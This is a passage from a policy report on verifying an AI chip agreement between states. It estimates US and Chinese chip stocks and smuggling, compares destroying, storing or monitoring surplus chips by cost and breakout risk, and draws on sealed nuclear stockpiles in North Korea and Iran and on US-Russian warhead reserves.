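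- The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, expects the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 to 3.5 H100s, depending on the number format, so this is at most about 560,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of the disagreement is about units. Huawei's recent flagship chips contain two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips. A treaty would have to define what counts as one chip.

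Smuggling adds more uncertainty than production does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes public, which could be from 10% to 80%.

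Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which is another sign of chip smuggling. Beijing may know where many of these chips are and could declare them, but Washington would have trouble telling an honest declaration from one that left out half a million chips.

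ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total from all sources at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent or have built, many of them in Southeast Asia. A deal between only two countries would miss those chips unless the host countries joined or the owners agreed to move them. The total also does not account for chips that have burned out, so a state could claim that any chips inspectors could not find had failed.

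Excluding the foreign data centres, ChinaTalk's figures add up to about 1.8 million chips. A margin of 5% either way spans 180,000 chips, and Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips alone is about seven times as wide.

Counting American chips is easier because the sellers publish so much. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, based mainly on revenue and prices, gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is within 3% of Nvidia's, but its figure for Blackwell, the more powerful generation, is about 15% too low.

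Precision also matters more for the American stock. By the previous section's estimates, 5% of it is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's entire stock.

Greenblatt's 5% margin therefore seems achievable for American chips if the manufacturers let inspectors see their records. Achieving it for Chinese chips would probably take several years of inspections in China.

### Which option suffers most from hidden chips

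Undeclared chips weaken every option. They weaken complete destruction the most, because a rival that complied would have no chips left to respond with, and permitted use the least, because the rival could switch its declared chips to training within hours. Storage falls in between.

Owners also have more incentive to declare chips under permitted use than under a destruction agreement, because they can keep earning money from the chips instead of losing them. A state that anticipated a destruction agreement would have good reason to start hiding chips early, which undermines Greenblatt's expectation that records will stay accurate until late.

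One advantage of destruction is that if a treaty banned all AI chips, any working chip that inspectors found would prove a violation. Under permitted use, the operators of a hidden cluster can get spare parts and engineers from a legal industry, and can claim that their activity is part of it. Partial destruction, which Greenblatt proposes, would leave that industry in place.

Baker describes how the early nuclear non-proliferation system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. Inspectors of AI chips face the same problem. Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden AI capacity by following chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, since many small sites can now train a model together. That works well for chips not yet made, but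 inspectors have to trace those already sold through sales records, customs data and informants.

A government that favours destruction has reason to start by having owners register their chips. Owners have less reason to hide chips while they can still use the ones they declare. Registering first also gives inspectors time to compare the declarations with factory and customs records before anyone decides how many chips to scrap.

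## What destruction and storage would waste

Destroying or storing chips gives up the work they would have done while the agreement lasted. If governments compensate the owners, they take on this loss without reducing it. When the agreement ends, a state that stored its chips can switch them back on instead of buying new ones, so storage saves at most what replacements would cost at that time.

### The stock and what it does now

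The chips in Epoch AI's sales data from 2022 to late 2025 cost their buyers about $304 billion and have a combined capacity of about 18 million H100-equivalents. Computing power has become cheaper since many of them were sold. An H100 costs about $25,000. Nvidia's newer B200 costs about $37,000 but has about 2.5 times the capacity, so its price per H100-equivalent is about $14,600. At that price, replacing today's stock of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents would cost about $590 billion.

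That figure leaves out servers, networks, buildings and power supply. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that rate, replacing the whole stock and the infrastructure around it would cost $2 trillion. Destroying the chips would leave the buildings and grid connections intact, so the lower figure is closer to what destruction would cost.

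Nobody has published a worldwide figure for the share of chips that serve users. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same source's estimates for the five largest frontier developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total running then at 12 to 16 million. If all five developers split their chips as OpenAI did, frontier research and training used about 3 million H100-equivalents, a fifth to a quarter of the worldwide total.

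The rest were used to run chatbots, select advertisements and social media posts, or do work for cloud customers, some of whom were training smaller models. An agreement that stopped only frontier research might therefore leave about a quarter of the stock unused, or 10 million H100-equivalents today. That share could be smaller by now because demand from users has grown very fast in 2026.

### How long a chip stays useful

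AI chips rarely wear out. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100s nine years after Nvidia launched the model, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after launch. The chips still worked, though many had been in use for less time than those figures imply. Records of individual failures also suggest that chips last. NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% counts interruptions to one of Meta's training runs, and most of those interruptions did not require a new chip.

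The dispute is about how long old chips stay profitable. According to Compute Law Blog, Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of servers over six years in their accounts, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five. Amazon used six years until 2025, and IntuitionLabs, citing company filings, says it shortened the period for only part of its fleet. Sceptics think three years is more realistic. *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry estimated big technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion in total from 2026 to 2028.

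*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, explains the sceptics' reasoning. A data centre has a limited power supply, so once enough newer chips are available, its operator can earn more by running those instead. The old chips then need a buyer with a data centre, and most potential buyers are trying to sell old chips themselves. CITP expected old chips to sell, but at prices too low to justify a life of five or six years.

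Rents for H100s have so far risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most observers had expected them to fall steeply as newer chips arrived, but customers then booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a model launched in 2020, under contracts that run into 2029.

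EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, four years after the first deliveries. At that rate, a chip rented around the clock brings in $24,000 a year, nearly its original price, although the rent also has to cover power, buildings and staff. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

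These prices favour the longer lifetimes, but they come from a shortage. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers a more lasting reason for demand: companies can run freely downloadable models on older chips, and the cheapest suitable model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn sells data on computing prices, and its argument still depends on new chips remaining scarce or expensive. An agreement could ease the shortage by moving research chips to serving customers, or worsen it by banning new chips.

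### What a stored chip is worth

Suppose a state stores a new $37,000 B200 chip. The performance a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the same computing power would cost a quarter as much, or $9,250, after five years.

The stored chip would also use more electricity than a newer one doing the same work. A B200 and its share of the data centre's overheads draw up to about 2,400 watts, according to Epoch AI, which would cost about $1,680 a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, so a chip bought five years from now would do the same work for about $470 a year. Over five years of use, the stored chip would cost about $6,100 more to run. Subtracting this from $9,250 leaves a value of about $3,200, or 9% of the original price.

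| Years in storage | Cost of equal new computing power | Extra electricity over five years of use | Value of stored chip | Share of original price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $37,000 | $0 | $37,000 | 100% |
| 1 | $28,000 | $1,900 | $26,100 | 71% |
| 2 | $21,300 | $3,400 | $17,900 | 48% |
| 3 | $16,100 | $4,500 | $11,600 | 31% |
| 5 | $9,250 | $6,100 | $3,200 | 9% |
| 10 | $2,300 | $7,800 | None | 0% |

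On these assumptions, a chip becomes worthless after a little over six years. It still works, but buying a new one would cost less than paying for the old one's electricity. Storing chips for five years therefore wastes about 91% of their value, while destroying them wastes all of it.

The estimate is probably too low for a world short of chips. By the same price trend, the computing power of an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2020 should now be worth about $2,300. But Hashrate Index, a company that publishes computing prices, reports used A100s selling for $7,800 to $18,900. Buyers pay these prices partly because they cannot get enough new chips at list price. Stored chips would also keep more of their value if progress slowed. If price and efficiency improved at half the historical rate, the B200 would retain 39% of its value after five years. If an agreement froze chip development, it would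 lose almost no value.

### What storage and monitored use cost

There are no published costs for a sealed chip store, so any figure is a guess. Suppose a site holding a million H100-equivalents needs 200 guards and inspectors at $200,000 a year each, plus $10 million a year for the building, climate control and seals. That comes to $50 million a year, or $50 per H100-equivalent. Even a decade of storage would cost little compared with the chips' original price.

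Leaving the chips in their racks would cost far more than crating them, because an expensive building would sit idle. If half of New Carlisle's $50,000 per H100-equivalent paid for buildings, power and cooling that last 20 years, idling them would waste $1,250 a year per H100-equivalent. Crating the chips and giving the data centre to another user avoids most of that loss. Crating is the cheapest form of storage, and also one of the safest because it lengthens breakout time.

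Monitored use requires more spending than destruction or storage, but a million H100s would earn about $24 billion a year at today's rents. They would use nearly $1 billion of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 500 inspectors at $200,000 each would add $100 million. Security measures that slowed the chips by 5% would lose about $1.2 billion in rent, so negotiators should care more about how much monitoring slows the chips than about how many inspectors it needs.

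Rental prices would fall if an agreement moved 10 million H100-equivalents from research to customers all at once. But even at half today's price, the chips would earn about $120 billion in the first year, or about $110 billion after electricity. That is several times what they would be worth after five years in storage. Most of the waste therefore comes from switching the chips off, and destroying them adds comparatively little.

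### When destroying beats storing

A government choosing between destruction and storage can compare the two with a simple rule. Destruction is better when

*p* × *H* > *V* − *C*

where

- *p* is how much destroying the chips, instead of storing them, reduces the probability of breakout;
- *H* is the harm that a breakout would do, in dollars;
- *V* is the value the chips would have when they came out of storage;
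- *C* is the cost of storing them until then.

The table applies the rule to 10 million surplus H100-equivalents under two sets of assumptions. The first assumes a long halt meant to prevent a catastrophe, with harm set at $100 trillion, about a year of world output. The second assumes a short pause in which a breakout would mainly give the violator a commercial and military advantage. Values come from the storage table above, and the calculations exclude interest.

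| | Long halt | Short pause |
|---|---|---|
| Time in storage (guess) | 5 years | 2 years |
| *V*, value on release | $12.5 billion | $71 billion |
| *C*, storage cost (guess) | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| *V* − *C*, net value kept | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| *H*, harm of breakout (guess) | $100 trillion | $500 billion |
| *p*, reduction in probability (guess) | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
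| *p* × *H*, harm avoided | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Better option | Destroy | Store |
| Lowest *p* that justifies destruction | 0.01 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

Past price trends support the values on release, but the size of the surplus is an extrapolation, and the estimates of the harm and its probability, *p*, are little more than opinions. In the long halt, the answer would change only if *p* were at least a hundred times smaller than assumed. In the short pause, storing would still be the better choice if *p* were ten times larger.

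Someone who expects a catastrophe can therefore almost ignore what the chips are worth, and should ask whether *p* is positive. It might not be, because destruction may barely slow a violator if factories keep running, and a state with hidden chips would gain more from cheating if its rival had destroyed its chips. If destruction therefore made breakout more likely, a larger estimate of the harm would strengthen the case for storage.

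The same rule applies to the choice between idling chips and running them on approved work. Running the 10 million chips for five years might be worth several hundred billion dollars, allowing for falling rents. Under the long-halt assumptions, switching them off would be worthwhile only if it reduced the probability of breakout by at least a few tenths of a percentage point. Under the short-pause assumptions, no plausible reduction would be enough, because two years of use would probably be worth nearly half of the $500 billion harm, and a violator with running chips is unlikely to be that much more dangerous than one with stored chips.

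### The value of waiting

Storage gives governments time to learn how serious the danger is. They can release the chips if it proves overstated or destroy them if it proves real. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices open "option value", and it usually favours reversible choices.

The rule above overstates the value of storage because it leaves out the chance that the chips are never released. *V* should be multiplied by the chance of release. If that chance is 20% in the long halt, the expected value of the chips is $2.5 billion, which barely covers the cost of storing them. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and by then the chips would be worthless if manufacturers had kept improving their products. In the short pause, storage would still be worth about $34 billion after costs if the chance of release were 50%.

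Factories could replace the capacity of destroyed chips within about a year if they kept running. Keeping some chips would be much more valuable if governments also closed the factories, because reversing the decision would then require rebuilding an industry.

The main reply to the argument for waiting is that a violator has the same option. If governments can release stored chips in good times, one of them can also seize the chips in bad times, at the moment that suits it best. The chips also remain useful for dangerous work after they lose their commercial value. After six years in storage, a million B200s might not be worth their electricity bill to a cloud company. A state racing to build a forbidden model would still pay that bill, and better algorithms would let it get more from the same chips.

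Governments can make the option of releasing stored chips less useful to a violator than to themselves. Crating the chips might delay a peaceful release by three months, during which they would lose about a tenth of their remaining value, but the same delay would give other states time to respond to a breakout. An agreement could also require the chips to be destroyed after two or three years unless the parties agreed to release them, since stored chips lose about half their value in two years and over two-thirds in three. That would keep the option while it was worth most, but a state tempted to break out would know it had to act before the deadline.

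## Sealed nuclear stockpiles in North Korea and Iran

North Korea in the 1990s and Iran after 2015 both kept nuclear equipment or material on their own territory under seals and cameras from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. A state that stored its surplus chips at home under monitoring would be in a similar position. Both countries later resumed the work they had stopped. Other governments found out quickly but failed to prevent it in both cases.

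### North Korea's fuel rods

The spent fuel from North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon contained plutonium. To use the plutonium in a bomb, North Korea first had to separate it from the rest of the fuel in a chemical plant, a step called reprocessing. In the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing plant. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, it also agreed to help find a safe way to store the spent fuel, and later to dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. In return, it would get fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material.

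The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker described the storage to the US Senate in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004). American and North Korean teams packed about 8,000 rods into 400 steel canisters and kept them in a deep pool, which IAEA inspectors fitted with seals and monitoring devices. The packing lasted from 1995 to June 2000. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

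In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries from December. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, but the reprocessing dates are those North Korean officials gave Hecker.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea tells the IAEA that it is ending the freeze |
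| 21–24 December | It cuts seals and disables cameras at the reactor, the fuel pool, the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant |
| 27 December | It orders the inspectors to leave |
| Mid-January 2003 | Reprocessing begins |
| 12 February | The IAEA's board refers the case to the UN Security Council |
| 9 April | The Security Council expresses "concern" |
| End of June | Reprocessing ends |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device |

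By this account, North Korea went from the first broken seal to separated plutonium in about six months. Hecker could not confirm this. He saw that the rods were gone from the pool, and a canister he picked at random was empty, but he could not tell whether the plant had run in early 2003. The claim is consistent with the plant's stated capacity of 110 tonnes of fuel a year, at which 50 tonnes would take five and a half months, but North Korean officials supplied both figures.

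The seals gave prompt warning of the breach, but no information about what happened next. In April 2003 North Korean officials claimed to have finished reprocessing all the rods, but the Congressional Research Service reported that few people believed them. By their later account, more than two months of work still remained at that point. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) warned that recreating the freeze might be impossible, because nobody could confirm what North Korea had done since the inspectors left. Inspectors did reseal the Yongbyon plants in July 2007, after the nuclear test. North Korea had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant in September 2008 and ended all cooperation in April 2009.

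The freeze still kept North Korea from making up to 48 kg of plutonium, more than the sealed rods contained, because the small reactor can make about 6 kg a year and sat idle for eight years. A larger reactor also deteriorated during the freeze. North Korean officials said it had been within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994, but Hecker found cracked concrete and corroded steel and judged that finishing it would take much more than a year. The sealed rods, by contrast, were still usable after eight years. This supports the earlier finding that an agreement can delay a violator more by dismantling data centres than by sealing the chips inside them.

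### Iran's centrifuges, uranium and reactor

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers covered three kinds of asset, one of which was centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb, which is 0.7% in natural uranium and about 90% in weapons-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* reports that Iran cut the centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment site, from over 16,000 to 5,060 and stored the dismantled ones under IAEA seal.

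Iran moved 328 advanced centrifuges from the pilot plant at Natanz to a hall in the main plant at the same site, according to the IAEA (2016). By January 2017, it had also moved surplus centrifuges there from its underground plant at Fordow.

Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium, about 11 tonnes, to Russia in December 2015 and kept less than 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium, workers removed the core and filled it with concrete.

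The Obama administration estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

| Asset | Treatment under the deal | What happened after May 2018 |
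|---|---|---|
| Surplus centrifuges | Sealed storage at Natanz | Iran began reinstalling advanced machines in September 2019, after 16 months |
| Enriched uranium | Mostly shipped to Russia | Iran passed 300 kg in July 2019, after 14 months, and had about 9,900 kg by June 2025 |
| Arak reactor | Core removed and filled with concrete | Still under construction in June 2025, after seven years |

These intervals are longer than Iran needed. It kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, then broke them one at a time to put pressure on the other parties. In November 2024 it responded to a censure by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The Arak reactor is the best evidence that disabling equipment keeps it out of use longer than sealing it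 does. But Iran had little reason to hurry there, since its centrifuges offered a faster route to a bomb and the deal had promised foreign help with a new reactor design.

Iran could also build new centrifuges, so the sealed ones mattered less over time. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make them, and it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Stored AI chips would likewise matter less as factories made new ones.

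### Why the uranium mattered more than the machines

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year. The 5,060 machines that the deal left at Natanz could do about 4,550 units a year, so they would need almost 13 months to make that much, close to the official estimate.

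If the same machines started with 60% uranium, they would need about 44 kg of it and 56 units of work, assuming waste at 20%. That would take four and a half days, plus the time to rearrange the plant, because about 99% of the work has already been done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Limiting the centrifuges gave Iran a breakout time of a year only because Iran had so little enriched uranium. The 300 kg it was allowed to keep contained at most 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half of the 22.5 kg in 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

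A stored chip is more like a centrifuge than like enriched uranium, because it holds no finished work. The closest thing to enriched uranium is a partly trained model. If a violator had secretly saved a model 99% of the way through a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a million chips would need about three and a half hours to finish the run, compared with 15 days for the whole run. An agreement that seals chips therefore also needs rules for saved models, which are much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

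### What inspectors have seen since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day of the first strikes, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. By the arithmetic above, the 60% uranium was enough for ten bombs. The agency can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in or where it is.

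Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement in November. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under military attack. A second war began on 28 February.

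Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in early June 2026. They had not visited any declared site since, according to a statement by four Western governments in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). That September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says China and Russia are unlikely to support new penalties.

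Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by mid-November the inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They also know that Iran's newest enrichment plant is at Isfahan, but not exactly where. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began.

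### What made warning useful or useless

Warning helps only if other states can and will respond before the violator finishes. Governments had six months in North Korea's case, but their options were poor. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and the CIA thought North Korea might already have one or two weapons. The IAEA's board took over seven weeks from the first broken seal to refer the case to the Security Council, which took another eight weeks to express concern.

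At that pace, inspectors' warnings about chips would often come too late to stop a training run. By the earlier estimates, a state that had sealed a million chips in their racks could finish a large run in three to five weeks, before the case reached the Security Council. If the chips were crated but a data centre was ready, the run would take one and a half to three and a half months, and could also finish before the council expressed concern. Diplomacy this slow would have enough time only if the chips were crated and the state had no data centre for them.

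Governments can save time by agreeing in advance how to respond to a breach. Under the Iran deal, any party that accused Iran of a serious breach could restore UN sanctions without a new vote that a permanent member could veto. But the sanctions returned only in September 2025, six years after Iran passed the uranium limit. The European parties had hoped to save the deal, and the United States had weakened its claim to use the procedure by leaving the deal. Agreeing on an automatic response is therefore of little use if every party with the right to start it has a reason to wait.

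Israel and the United States eventually bombed the enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the plants, but they also ended the inspections, and nobody outside Iran can now be sure where the uranium is. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had already taken "special measures" of protection, so it may have moved some of the uranium beforehand. A million chips would be harder to move, because an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg and the whole stock would weigh about 16,000 tonnes. A state could still remove a few per cent of the chips before an attack, and attacking the United States or China would be far more dangerous than attacking Iran.

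### Where chips differ

In some ways, stored chips are riskier than the nuclear material was. North Korea had to reprocess its fuel, turn the plutonium into metal and build a weapon, and each step took time. Chips need electricity, cooling and a building, but no further processing. Spent fuel is also dangerously radioactive, and Hecker thought that storing the rods anywhere else would have been a serious health hazard, whereas chips can sit safely in any dry warehouse.

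Sealed chips would have another advantage over sealed nuclear material, because each side could respond to a violation in kind. When North Korea broke its seals, the United States had no sealed stock of its own. In a deal between the United States and China, either side could answer a violation by unsealing its own chips, without a vote or an attack. This should deter a government that wants an advantage over its rival. It would do little to reassure someone who thinks any large training run could end in catastrophe, because the other side would respond with a second one.

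Both countries resumed their programmes openly, after the other side had withdrawn what it promised. North Korea ended its freeze when oil deliveries stopped because of its alleged enrichment programme, and Iran resumed enriching uranium beyond the agreed limits after the United States left the deal. Both had kept sealed assets at home that they could use again if the other side did not keep its promises. Chip owners would probably insist on storing their chips at home for the same reason.

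Storing chips abroad would be safer than storing them at home. When the deal failed, Iran did not get back the uranium it had sent to Russia and had to enrich more. Similarly, a state whose chips were in another country would have to make new ones, seize the old ones or persuade the host to return them. But the host would gain influence over both powers, and could give in to pressure from one of them or use the chips itself. The United States would be trusting the host with most of the world's AI computing power, so storing part of the surplus abroad seems more realistic than storing all of it.

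## Irreversibility and reserve stockpiles in nuclear disarmament

Like North Korea and Iran, the United States and Russia have kept the means to undo their own disarmament. Since the Cold War, they have taken thousands of warheads off missiles and bombers and stored many of them intact, even though both have repeatedly endorsed the principle that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible.

Nuclear disarmament is never fully irreversible, because a state that has built nuclear weapons knows how to build them again, but some cuts are slower, costlier and more visible to undo than others. To comply with New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, and it could reopen them. The 12 submarines that will replace this fleet have only 16 tubes each. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, calculates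 that the fleet will go from 336 tubes, as originally built, to 192, and that the new hull design will lock in the cut for half a century. No treaty required this second reduction, but it will be much harder to reverse than the first.

### Promises of irreversible cuts

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made the most specific promise in March 1997. In Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), they agreed to negotiate START III, a treaty limiting each country to 2,000–2,500 strategic warheads (those for long-range missiles and bombers) by the end of 2007. Both countries would also open their warhead inventories to each other and destroy warheads, "to promote the irreversibility of deep reductions" and to prevent a rapid increase in warhead numbers. Talks would begin only after an earlier treaty, START II,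 entered into force, but it never did, and the two countries never concluded START III.

The principle of irreversibility also appears in the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and five nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. The 2000 conference adopted 13 practical steps, one of which applied irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and arms control. The 2010 conference committed all members to apply irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations. Neither text defined irreversibility or set a test for it. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to make no progress on disarmament, according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

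*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2011), by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo of the London verification group VERTIC, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, set by how hard it would be to rearm. The British scholar Nick Ritchie argued in 2023 that irreversible disarmament means dismantling the whole complex of institutions, skills and factories behind the weapons.

By Ritchie's standard, the United States came closest to an irreversible step when it stopped mass-producing plutonium cores, the part of a warhead that starts the nuclear explosion. Timothy Morrison, a former White House official, recalled in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026) that construction of the Rocky Flats plant near Denver began in July 1951 and that the plant was making cores in 1953. Production there stopped in 1989. In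 2015 Congress ordered the government to reach 80 cores a year by 2030. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the factory meant to make 50 of those will not be finished until between 2032 and 2035. Environmental law accounts for some of the delay, but the plant closure has still proved harder to undo than any of the treaty cuts.

### How the reserves came about

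The Pentagon had adopted a policy of reversible cuts before the Clinton–Yeltsin statement. Under its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, it planned for the START II reductions but kept many of the withdrawn warheads as a "hedge", so that the United States could rebuild its forces if reform in Russia failed. Later administrations kept the hedge and broadened its purpose. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) quotes the 2010 review, which described the hedge as protection against technical faults or "a fundamental deterioration of the security environment".

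The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 "operationally deployed" strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but did not require either to destroy any. They could comply by moving warheads from missiles into storage. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It also did not limit stored warheads, but it did cap launchers at 800, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that negotiators wanted to stop either country from expanding its deployed forces quickly, so they limited the launchers that stored warheads would need. Launchers are easier to count than warheads.

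Even warheads that a government no longer wants can remain intact for decades. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023, and at that rate it would need 19 years to clear its present backlog. Workers dismantle the warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, which now stores about 20,000 plutonium cores, more than five for every warhead in the American military stockpile. Some new bombs reuse the nuclear components of older ones, so dismantling a warhead without disposing of its core is partly reversible. The United States and Russia agreed to dispose of some surplus plutonium, but that agreement collapsed.

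### How many warheads could return, and how fast

The figures below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that the Federation of American Scientists has updated with estimates for 2026.

| Warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, long-range | 1,670 | 1,796 |
| Deployed, short-range | 100 | 0 |
| In reserve | 1,930 | 2,604 |
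| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

Russia has about 810 reserve warheads for long-range missiles and bombers, compared with about 1,830 for the United States. Russia's reserve looks larger because it also includes 1,794 warheads for short-range weapons.

Returning stored warheads to missiles and bombers is called uploading. It is possible because the United States and Russia met their treaty limits partly by leaving missiles with fewer warheads than they can carry. An American submarine missile has room for eight but carries four or five on average. Land-based Minuteman missiles carry one each, although some could carry three.

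Knox estimates how far each country could go with its existing warheads and delivery systems. The table shows running totals across the stages, starting with the fastest. The estimates for Russia are a year older than those above, so the starting figures differ slightly.

| Stage | Time needed | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before uploading | – | 1,670 | 1,718 |
| After loading bombers | Weeks | 2,150 | 2,104 |
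| After loading submarines | Months | 3,100 | 2,456 |
| After loading land-based missiles | Years | 3,500 | 2,832 |

The United States could roughly double its deployed long-range force. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put Russia's maximum increase at 60%, a figure from their 2023 analysis. Their latest count of 810 reserve warheads allows an increase of only 45%. Other analysts think Russia could upload thousands more warheads than Knox estimates, because outsiders know little about its stores or its capacity to make new ones.

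How long it would take to load reserve weapons is also uncertain. Crews can arm bombers within hours or days if the weapons are already at the base. Knox estimates that arming the whole American submarine fleet would take about six months, depending on when boats return from patrol. Land-based missiles take longest because crews must work through hundreds of scattered silos. Some Minuteman missiles would first need new hardware to hold and release several warheads, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

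### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia free to load reserve warheads onto their deployed missiles. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington refused. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

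On 6 February DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president so directed. *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, a Cipher Brief article, quotes this statement. It also quotes Charles Richard, a retired admiral who commanded America's nuclear forces, urging the government to start loading more warheads on land-based missiles and reopen the closed submarine tubes. Reopening the tubes would add less than it might seem, because the 280 working tubes already have room for 2,240 warheads and only about 1,920 are available.

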